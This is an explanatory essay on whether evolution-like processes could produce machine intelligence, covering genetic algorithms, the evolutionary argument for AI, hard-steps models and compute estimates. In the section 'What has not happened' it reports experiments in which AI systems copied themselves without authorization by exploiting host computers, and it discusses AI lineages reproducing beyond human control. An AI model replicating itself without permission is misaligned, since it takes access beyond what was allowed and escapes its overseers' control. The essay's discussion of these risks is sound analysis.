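# Evolution as a route to machine intelligence, and what constrains it

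## What it means to evolve a machine intelligence

Evolving a machine intelligence means producing one through a process like natural selection: making many slightly different versions of a program, copying the ones that do better, changing the copies a little, and repeating. Evolution by natural selection produced human intelligence from single-celled ancestors, without a plan. Since nothing else has produced human intelligence, some biologists and computer scientists ask whether the same process, run on machines, could produce intelligence again. People might use it as a tool, much as a farmer breeds cattle, or it might run by itself among machines that copy themselves.

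### Variation, heredity and selection

One of Darwin's examples was the wolf. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

Evolution by natural selection depends on variation, heredity and selection. Variation means that individuals differ. Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble everyone else. Selection means that some variants leave more offspring than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* article covers the long argument over whether he got them exactly right. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes an awkward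 case in which two variants leave the same number of offspring per parent on average, but one takes over because it breeds twice as fast. The three conditions are still good enough to work with, and they can be applied to software because they don't require cells, DNA or sex.

A wolf pup inherits DNA, and its legs grow from those instructions. Biologists call the hereditary material the genotype and the resulting characteristics the phenotype. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) gives size, shape, metabolism and patterns of movement as examples of phenotype. The Danish geneticist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both words in 1909, after experiments with beans. His mixed crop had a single average bean length, but it contained five purebred lines, each with its own average. When breeders selected the biggest beans from a mixed crop, the average tended to slide back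 in later generations, because they were choosing by phenotype and only the genotype is passed on. In software, the genotype might be a string of bits, a list of numbers or a piece of code, and the phenotype is the working system produced from it. The rule that turns the genotype into the phenotype is called the encoding.

Fitness in biology means expected reproductive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* article compares it to fragility, because a fragile glass may never break and a very fit animal may die childless through bad luck. The average number of offspring per year is not enough to determine fitness. Suppose one lineage has two offspring per parent every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but the steady lineage quadruples every two years while the other triples. Starting from one parent, the steady lineage has 1,024 descendants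 after ten years and the other has 243.

Fitness in an evolutionary algorithm is cruder. A programmer first defines how to score candidates, and the program then chooses which ones to copy according to their scores. This reverses the order in wolves, where whatever leads to more surviving pups counts as fit.

### An evolutionary algorithm by hand

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them, and keeps or copies the better ones. TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, an exercise from an American high school, gives a small example. The task is to find the number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. Each genotype is a string of five bits, and its phenotype is the number that string represents in binary, so 01101 is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. The fitness score is the square of that number. Because the answer is known to be 31, or 11111, it is easy to see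 how close the search is to finding it.

Coin tosses produced the first four strings. Their scores add up to 1,170, an average of 292.5, and each string's expected number of copies is its score divided by that average. The string 11000 scores 576, so its expected number is 1.97. Because copies must be whole, the algorithm spins a roulette wheel, weighted by score, four times to fill the four places in the next generation. Mutation then changes some of the copied bits. If each bit has a one-in-ten chance of flipping, about two of the twenty bits flip per generation. The first four rows below come from the exercise; the mutations and the second set of spins are made up but typical.

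| Generation | String | How it arose | Number | Score | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01101 | coin tosses | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0 | 11000 | coin tosses | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0 | 01000 | coin tosses | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 10011 | coin tosses | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 01101 | exact copy | 13 | 169 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 11100 | 11000, third bit flipped | 28 | 784 | 2.04 | 2 |
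| 1 | 11000 | exact copy | 24 | 576 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 00011 | 10011, first bit flipped | 3 | 9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 11110 | 11100, fourth bit flipped | 30 | 900 | | |
| 2 | 11100 | exact copy | 28 | 784 | | |
| 2 | 01000 | 11000, first bit flipped | 8 | 64 | | |
| 2 | 11000 | exact copy | 24 | 576 | | |

The average score rises from 292.5 to 384.5 to 581, and the best number from 24 to 28 to 30, without anyone telling the program which bit to change.

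The run was also somewhat wasteful. Half the mutations did damage, and one of them, in the last generation, recreated 01000, a string that had died out in the first population. The algorithm keeps no record of its failures, so it can test the same bad string again. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made the same point about natural evolution, where there is no way to keep track of the genetic combinations already tried.

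A less visible loss occurred in the last column of bits. Two of the original strings ended in 1, as the perfect answer does, but both lineages died out. By generation 2 every string ends in 0, so 11111 can't appear until a random mutation flips a last bit to 1. Many genetic algorithms reduce this problem with crossover, which joins the front of one parent to the back of another. Joining the first two bits of 11000 to the last three of 01101 would have made 11101, or 29, in a single step.

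This took twelve scorings on a problem with only 32 possible answers, so listing them all would have been sensible. The method makes sense when there are too many candidates to list and nobody knows how to calculate the best one.

### Gradient descent, and how much to design in advance

Engineers train today's leading AI systems mainly by another method, gradient descent. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training measures the network's error on some examples, computes how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and then adjusts all the parameters at once to reduce it. Suppose a single parameter w has error (w − 3)². At w = 1 the slope is −4, so the error falls as w rises. A step of one tenth of the slope's size raises w to 1.4 and reduces the error from 4 to 2.56. The slope gave the direction, so there was no need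 to compare different values of w. (Evolution strategies are somewhere between the two methods. They change the parameters at random, then move them towards the changes that scored well.) Gradient descent is still a search, though, and Turing described learning in general as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. People also choose the design within which gradient descent searches. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Awni Hannun, 2021) lists four parts of that design: the network's architecture, the learning criterion, the optimization algorithm and the regularization, which limits the model's complexity so that it performs better on new data.

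How much of that design should people fix beforehand? Hannun lays out four places to start, from the least designed to the most.

1. **Emergent evolution.** The designer specifies only a simple world, such as a grid of cells with rules for how each cell changes from one moment to the next. Nobody puts in anything that copies itself. Replication, mutation and competition all have to arise from the rules.
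2. **Meta-evolutionary algorithms.** The designer starts with things that already replicate, along with a first version of the encoding, the evaluation and the method of reproduction. Some or all of that machinery can then evolve too.
3. **Evolutionary algorithms.** The machinery stays fixed and only the genotypes change, as in the five-bit example.
4. **Machine learning.** People typically fix one architecture by hand, and training adjusts the parameters inside it.

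Moving up this list towards emergent evolution means making fewer assumptions, and Hannun defines an assumption as any modelling choice that narrows what the system could ever reach. The five-bit encoding is one. If the right answer had been 40, no amount of selection would have found it, because five bits stop at 31. A sixth bit fixes that and doubles the number of strings to search. Hannun writes the general trade-off as a choice of the starting point S that minimizes

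A(S) + T(S)

where A(S) is the total size of the assumptions and T(S) is the computing time needed to reach machine intelligence. Fewer assumptions leave less chance of having ruled out the answer by accident, but they mean more computation, much of it spent on behaviour of no interest. They also make success harder to recognize. In a big enough simulation with no built-in replicators, it may be difficult to tell whether evolution has started at all, never mind whether anything in there is intelligent.

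Nobody can calculate this sum, because the two terms have no common unit and Hannun leaves the computing time mostly unspecified. He favours meta-evolutionary algorithms, and his argument comes from the history of life. Single cells appeared soon after the Earth cooled, but large multicellular organisms took far longer, and by then nature already had DNA, mutation and recombination. A simulation could therefore start from a digital counterpart of that stage and skip the long wait. This is a reasonable hunch, but it depends on a curve of rising complexity that Hannun drew from his own judgement, and on the one history of life available. He also concedes that copying nature can be a mistake, since engineers developed aeroplanes through aerodynamics, not by breeding birds. His view had little practical support when he wrote, as he reported that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited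 improvements to machine learning and that designs made by people usually did better.

### Who controls reproduction

All four starting points leave open who selects once the system is running. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two settings. In the breeder setting, people set the criteria and control reproduction. Dog breeding works this way, and so does the five-bit example, where deleting the line of code that makes the copies would end the process. In the ecosystem setting, nobody chooses, and whatever persists and reproduces becomes more common, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic.

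The five-bit strings would be in the second setting if each were a small program that could copy itself in a shared memory, with no score. The fastest copier would fill the memory whether or not it did anything useful. People disagree about how close real AI systems are to this situation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the alarm is premature, but even he writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) also find the distinction between the two settings useful, but they doubt that regulators can do much with it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

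The idea of evolving machines is much older than computers, and in its early versions people control how the machines reproduce. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. In June 1863 he published a letter in The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He expected machines to become supreme but still need people for "the parturition of their young". Turing reckoned that writing a program able to pass as a person in conversation might take sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. The experimenter would try one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary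 material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation likely to fix it. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, turned the analogy into a working method called genetic algorithms, which he set out in a 1975 book. By the time of *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995), researchers were using them both to solve problems and to model evolution.

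### What has not happened

As far as is publicly known, no frontier AI system is mainly the product of evolution, though AI companies don't publish everything about how they build their models. Researchers do use evolutionary methods on parts of the problem, such as the searches over prompts and models that Müller and colleagues point to, but this is far from evolving the whole system. When their paper appeared in April 2026, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, still described AI systems that meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution as a future possibility.

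No lineage of AI systems is known to sustain itself without people. According to *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* (2022), computers could evolve to succeed humans only if they replicated completely without human intervention and kept getting better at it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and others in which they copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. To form a self-sustaining lineage, the copies would also have to make further copies, pass on differences that affect how well they spread, and keep finding computers to run on after people stop supplying them. Müller and colleagues think the copying in these experiments opens the way to the ecosystem setting, and they want regulators to act now, but they wrote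 in July 2026 that it is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

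## What human evolution shows, and what repeating it would cost

Some people argue that if evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making this argument by 1976. He thought animal minds showed that machine intelligence was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

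Almost all the controversy is about the argument's "if" clause. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two versions, depending on whether the engineers copy evolution's method.

### Two versions of the argument

The argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
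3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was not hard. Another premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced us. The conclusion is that genetic algorithms running on those computers should get comparable results, including human-level intelligence.

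Intelligence is "hard" to evolve, in the sense used here, if evolution rarely produces it even on planets with life. In an extreme case, workable designs would be so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets (a 1 followed by a thousand zeros), and Earth would have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligence is not hard to evolve if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with something as intelligent as people.

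Nobody in this debate disputes that human intelligence evolved, and Shulman and Bostrom grant that engineers will eventually achieve anything that isn't extremely difficult. The step from evolution to engineering needs more support, and Shulman gives some in his slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Evolution works through small random changes to what already exists, while people can use theory, planning and foresight. People used these to achieve fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all relatively hard for evolution. So the difficulty of evolving something should be an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it.

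But people have much less time and far fewer trials than evolution had, so confidence in engineers needs some other basis. Someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because sufficiently good engineers would also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution to solve. The argument is mostly useful to someone who thinks engineers can roughly match a blind search but isn't sure they can do much better.

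### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not establish the premise that it was not hard to evolve. Out of a million planets with life, perhaps 900,000 would produce beings able to consider the question if intelligence were easy to evolve, and perhaps one would if it were very hard. In both cases, all the beings who considered the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

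Bats and dolphins have sonar, but unlike intelligence, sonar isn't needed to ask questions about evolution. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without any, so finding it here is good evidence that it isn't. Shulman calls this inference sensible for sonar but "suspect" for intelligence.

Philosophers have two main answers to how much people should conclude from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, and you have to judge how the coin landed.

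The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the group of observers you count yourself among. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. On tails, only 1% of people are. So your room number is a hundred times likelier on heads, and the probability of heads is 100/101. (This depends on the reference class. If it contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the answer goes back to one half.)

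Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Before you look at the room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, since it creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads ends up at one half.

In the million-planet example, SSA favours neither hypothesis if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all of them find that intelligence evolved, whether it was easy or hard. SIA favours the easy hypothesis by 900,000 to 1, because under that hypothesis 900,000 times as many planets have observers. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as easy intelligence, somebody who accepts SIA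 should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not hard.

We arrived 4.5 billion years into Earth's history and see no aliens, so if intelligence evolved very quickly and spread everywhere, few observers would see what we see. The self-indication assumption (SIA) then tends to favour explanations on which intelligence is common but something stops it from spreading, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible. SIA can also turn a small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, since simulated observers might vastly outnumber the others. Neither point restores the case for intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

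SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it does so almost regardless of what biologists find. Another strange result of SIA is that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this. Those who don't must base the evolutionary argument on the details of Earth's history.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

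Intelligence had to evolve in our own line for us to ask how easily it evolves, so the useful evidence comes from cases that observers didn't have to find, such as intelligence in octopuses.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and people, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to get a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago, and they use tools, have some number sense and pass the mirror test of whether an animal recognizes its reflection.

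Flexible learning and tool use evolved independently several times on Earth, which biologists call convergent evolution. That would be unlikely if getting there from a worm's nervous system took extraordinary luck. Learning about clever animals should therefore lower the probability we assign to a huge barrier at that stage, which also lowers the total probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

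It lowers it by less than it first seems. Octopus or crow brains might work in a way that doesn't scale up. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. The animals also share whatever luck their common ancestor had. Eyes evolved in many separate lineages, for example, but they all use proteins called opsins, and they share regulatory genes such as PAX6 that the ancestor already had. Something similar could be true of neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. And some of the later luck may be shared too. Old data on relative brain size show little growth during the age of the dinosaurs and a rise after the asteroid impact that ended it, in which case crows and elephants may owe their chance to the same rock that people do. (This explanation works less well for octopuses.)

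The largest gap in the evidence from convergence is human-level intelligence, which no other living species has. Convergence therefore can't show that the last stretch, from crow or ape to person, is easy. The absence of other such species doesn't show that it is hard either, because the first species on a planet to get there tends to take over the niche and would usually be the only one. Humans have outlived all the other hominids and caused many extinctions.

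### Hard steps and late arrival

Timing gives a different kind of clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent observers took nearly 5 billion years to appear on Earth, close to the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years, which he took as the time available. The closeness is puzzling because evolution and the physics of stars seem unrelated.

Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long, the match would be a coincidence, which he saw no reason to expect. He concluded that it typically takes far longer than the time available, so nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

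On this view, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the consequences with someone who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. You only hear about the successes. Some locks take a fraction of a minute on average, while others would normally take ten or a hundred hours. In the successful runs, the difficult locks all take about the same time, because anyone who would have needed ten hours for one of them failed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a lock that normally takes a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful runs.

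So hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through a planet's habitable period, whatever their difficulty, with a similar gap left over at the end. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step m in a sequence of n hard steps as

m × t / (n + 1)

where t is the habitable lifetime. For the last step, this is n/(n + 1) of the lifetime. Carter's 10 billion years put humans a little before the halfway mark, which fits a single hard step best. Later estimates say that Earth will become uninhabitable much sooner, perhaps a billion years from now. That puts humans about 80% of the way through, and 4/5 fits four steps.

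The same model limits the number of steps. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time grows as the nth power of that time, so among planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first 80% of the period is 0.8ⁿ. This is 41% for four steps and 21% for seven, the latter matching Hanson's figure. Seven steps are therefore somewhat unlikely but far from ruled out, while a hundred would give about one chance in five billion. If the model is right, we can't have got here through hundreds of hard steps.

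When the hard steps occurred matters for AI, because an engineer who already has computers doesn't need to reinvent multicellular bodies. If the steps are few and spread over billions of years, it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though even one would be an obstacle. The model also leaves out one kind of bad luck. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can't scale up, and it fills the niches in which a better one might have appeared, then intelligence would be rare, but the timing of evolution on the planets that avoided this trap would not look unusual.

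Earth scientists have recently challenged the whole model. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animal multicellularity, and *Homo sapiens*. People suspect these steps were hard largely because each seems to have happened only once.

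Something might appear to have happened only once for other reasons. It may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures some 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestor of plants, and biologists know of only three such species. If this had happened a billion years earlier and the species had died out, nobody today would know. Or the first success may have prevented a second by taking the available resources or changing the environment. For example, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which probably prevents life from starting again from scratch.

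Mills and colleagues think humans arrived late because Earth was not habitable for us earlier. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term, and the atmosphere has only reliably provided that for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. The lack of oxygen is a pretty good reason for the delay, though Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it.

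Watson defends the model but accepts part of the point. He adds periods after a hard step during which the next one can't happen because the environment is still changing. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit drops from four steps to between two and three. His preferred candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. Telescopes may eventually help to settle this. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets, and if Watson is right, astronomers will almost certainly not find one that life produced. (Some planets may make oxygen without life, so they would need to look for gases such as methane alongside it.)

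The part of this disagreement that matters most for AI is the evolution of human intelligence, since building a computer doesn't require repeating earlier steps such as photosynthesis. Watson counts the human step as unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply in effect that most of the ingredients of human intelligence exist in other animals, and that our ancestors may have driven out any others that were getting close. The evolutionary argument depends most on this step, where the evidence is thinnest.

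Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the argument "perhaps moderate support" and SIA gives it strong support. That seems fair for the stretch between primitive nervous systems and clever animals. For the last stretch, SSA and the timing support, at most, the conclusion that it probably contains no more than one hard step.

### The computing bill

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers that can repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how powerful those computers would have to be.

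They count neurons because scoring candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and scoring a candidate for intelligence plausibly means running its brain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans add little to this total, since before agriculture they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether. The simulation has to run these neurons for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and finish within one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than real life.

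The remaining input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, and estimates of that differ enormously. The table multiplies it out.

| How the neuron is modelled | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Speed needed, in operations per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
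| Realistic electrical (Hodgkin–Huxley) model | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments, most expensive case | about 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The speeds range from 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The top of their range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low, since it would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second. This looks like a slip, and correcting it makes their conclusion stronger. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ would take about a century, 10³⁴ about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190 years.

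The last column is more useful for comparisons because it doesn't depend on how long the computation is allowed to run. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made a similar estimate to help forecast when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. The forecast depended on how much computation it would take to train such a system. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes Cotra's approach as treating the brain as a "proof of concept", since whatever computation went into "training" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence. One of her six ways of counting, the evolution anchor, includes all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. At the other extreme, the lifetime anchor includes only what a single human brain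 does while it matures.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's estimate of the total computation our ancestors performed. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, or about 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

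A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so without that rounding she would have got 3 × 10⁴¹, exactly the lowest figure in the table. The match gives the estimates less support than it seems to, because it depends on using Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure for computing per neuron, and because both estimates multiply a rough guess about the number of animals by another about how much computing an animal does.

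The largest AI training run as of September 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though larger runs may have followed. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times that. A company that repeated the whole training run once every second would need about six million years to reach Cotra's figure.

### What would change the bill

An engineer wouldn't copy all of this. Much of natural selection went into things that computers don't need, such as the chemistry that powers cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. Nature also rarely selects for intelligence itself, because brains use a lot of energy and often don't bring enough benefit to make up for it. An engineer could score candidates on intelligence directly and give them gradually harder tests. An engineer could also skip mutations that reliably kill, and wouldn't have to simulate an animal's whole life to measure its intelligence.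 And if Mills and colleagues are right that a lack of oxygen held evolution up for long periods, then the time it took overstates how much searching the problem required.

Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, all this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. Taking 5 off the lowest total leaves 3 × 10³⁶ operations, billions of times more than the largest training run. Taking off 10 leaves 3 × 10³¹, which is 60,000 times more. Taking off 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, about three seconds' work for that 2012 supercomputer. Taking 25 off the highest total leaves 3 × 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training run. This range is so wide that it isn't much of a guide to when evolution on computers will work. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction would be large enough.

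The estimates cover only brains, but animals evolved with bodies in a physical world. Sempere's concern about Cotra's number is that someone repeating evolution would have to simulate the environment too. If that takes about as much computation as the brains, the total only doubles, which is negligible on this scale. To matter, it would have to take thousands of times as much. Simulating a world down to its microscopic physics would take far more than that, and would make the whole project hopeless. Robots in the real world wouldn't need a simulation, but they'd evolve in real time, perhaps over millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that any of this realism is necessary. AI programs already learn in very abstract worlds, such as simple games and symbolic mathematics, and an environment designed to reward reasoning might well work better than a copy of the one animals evolved in. Nobody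 has shown how simple such an environment can be and still produce general intelligence.

The observation selection effect can also raise these estimates, which are all for one Earth. If only one in a thousand planets like ours produces intelligence, a reliable result requires simulating about a thousand Earths, which adds three orders of magnitude. If the odds are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer would ever be enough. So the evolution anchor, which people often treat as an upper limit on the computation that AI needs, is only a limit if evolution wasn't very lucky.

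A more basic objection to using the number for forecasts is that the evolution anchor assumes engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and there is no particular reason why they should be. The computation in a worm's nervous system mostly served to keep the worm alive. Selection could also pass on only a limited amount of information per generation, however much computing the animals did. According to a summary in *Bio Anchors*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky places the right comparison for training somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood, where an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the childhood end, which would make a fixed anchor out of date. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*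 that the anchors do hold methods fixed, since they estimate what a transformative model would need with the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight in her forecast, so these objections have limited effect on the rest of it. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls her report prescient in many ways and credits it with getting right the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves as developers use more computation. That success came from systems trained by gradient descent, so it is little evidence of how much computation it would take to evolve an AI system.

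## How fast selection can accumulate useful information

The computation needed to evolve something depends on how much each generation of selection achieves. Geneticists have worked on this question since the 1930s and still disagree about some of it. The easiest place to start is an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Take any measurable trait, such as leg length in wolves, and call it z. Call fitness w and the population's mean fitness w̄. A type that makes up a share x of this generation makes up xw/w̄ of the parentage of the next, so types with above-average fitness become more common. The mean of the trait therefore changes by

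Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

where δ is the average difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov, measures how far fitness and the trait go together, so it is positive if long-legged wolves leave more pups. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying, averaged (that is the E) so that parents with many offspring count for more.

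The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for wolves, bacteria and computer programs. If cleverer animals leave the same number of offspring as others on average, the covariance between intelligence and offspring number is zero, and selection won't raise intelligence, however much animals differ in it.

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and if offspring are exactly like their parents, δ is zero. That leaves

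Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

which is a version of the theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by its variance divided by its mean.

Suppose half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2. The mean is 1.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. The predicted rise in the mean is the variance divided by the mean, 0.25/1.5 or about 0.17, which takes it to 1.67. Counting offspring gives the same answer. If there are 50 parents of each type, the first type leaves 50 offspring and the second leaves 100, so two thirds of the next generation have fitness 2. The mean then rises to 1.8 and 1.89 over the next two generations. The gains shrink because selection uses up the variation it depends on, and the mean never passes 2 because selection alone can't produce a type fitter than the best one already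 present.

According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), Price and two later geneticists, Ewens and Edwards, argued that Fisher meant his theorem to describe only one part of the change in mean fitness. The other part vanishes in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. Outside those cases, mean fitness need not rise, although the theorem is easily misread as guaranteeing that it does. In a forest, for example, a taller tree gets more light by shading its neighbours, so tallness spreads, but once all the trees are tall they get no more light than before.

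### When mutation cancels selection

The five-bit search for the largest square shows both terms of the Price equation. Its first four strings had an average score of 292.5 and a variance of about 38,100, so selection should have raised the average by 130, to 423. The strings that the roulette wheel drew averaged 420.5. Mutation then lowered the average to 384.5.

Most mutations in living things do harm too, so the second term is usually negative. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the biological theory before adapting it to AI systems that design their successors, and stresses that Fisher's theorem no longer holds once mutation is appreciable. In the earlier example of a population with fitnesses 1 and 2, if a tenth of the fitter type's offspring mutate to fitness 1 and none mutate the other way, mean fitness stalls at 1.8, when 80% of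 the population has fitness 2. At that point, selection adds 0.089 per generation and mutation removes the same amount. A population that began entirely at fitness 2 would start with no variance for selection to act on, and its mean fitness would fall to the same 1.8.

If half the offspring mutate, the fitter type makes 2 × 0.5 = 1 unmutated copy of itself per generation. That is no more than its rival makes, and the fitter type dies out.

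The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 what this implies for the length of a genome. Suppose that the best sequence copies itself s times as fast as every other sequence, and that each letter has a probability u of coming out wrong. A sequence of L letters then copies itself perfectly with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). It survives only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so the maximum length is about

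L = ln(s)/u

Beyond the error threshold, the population loses its best sequence and drifts through the possible sequences instead of staying near the fittest ones.

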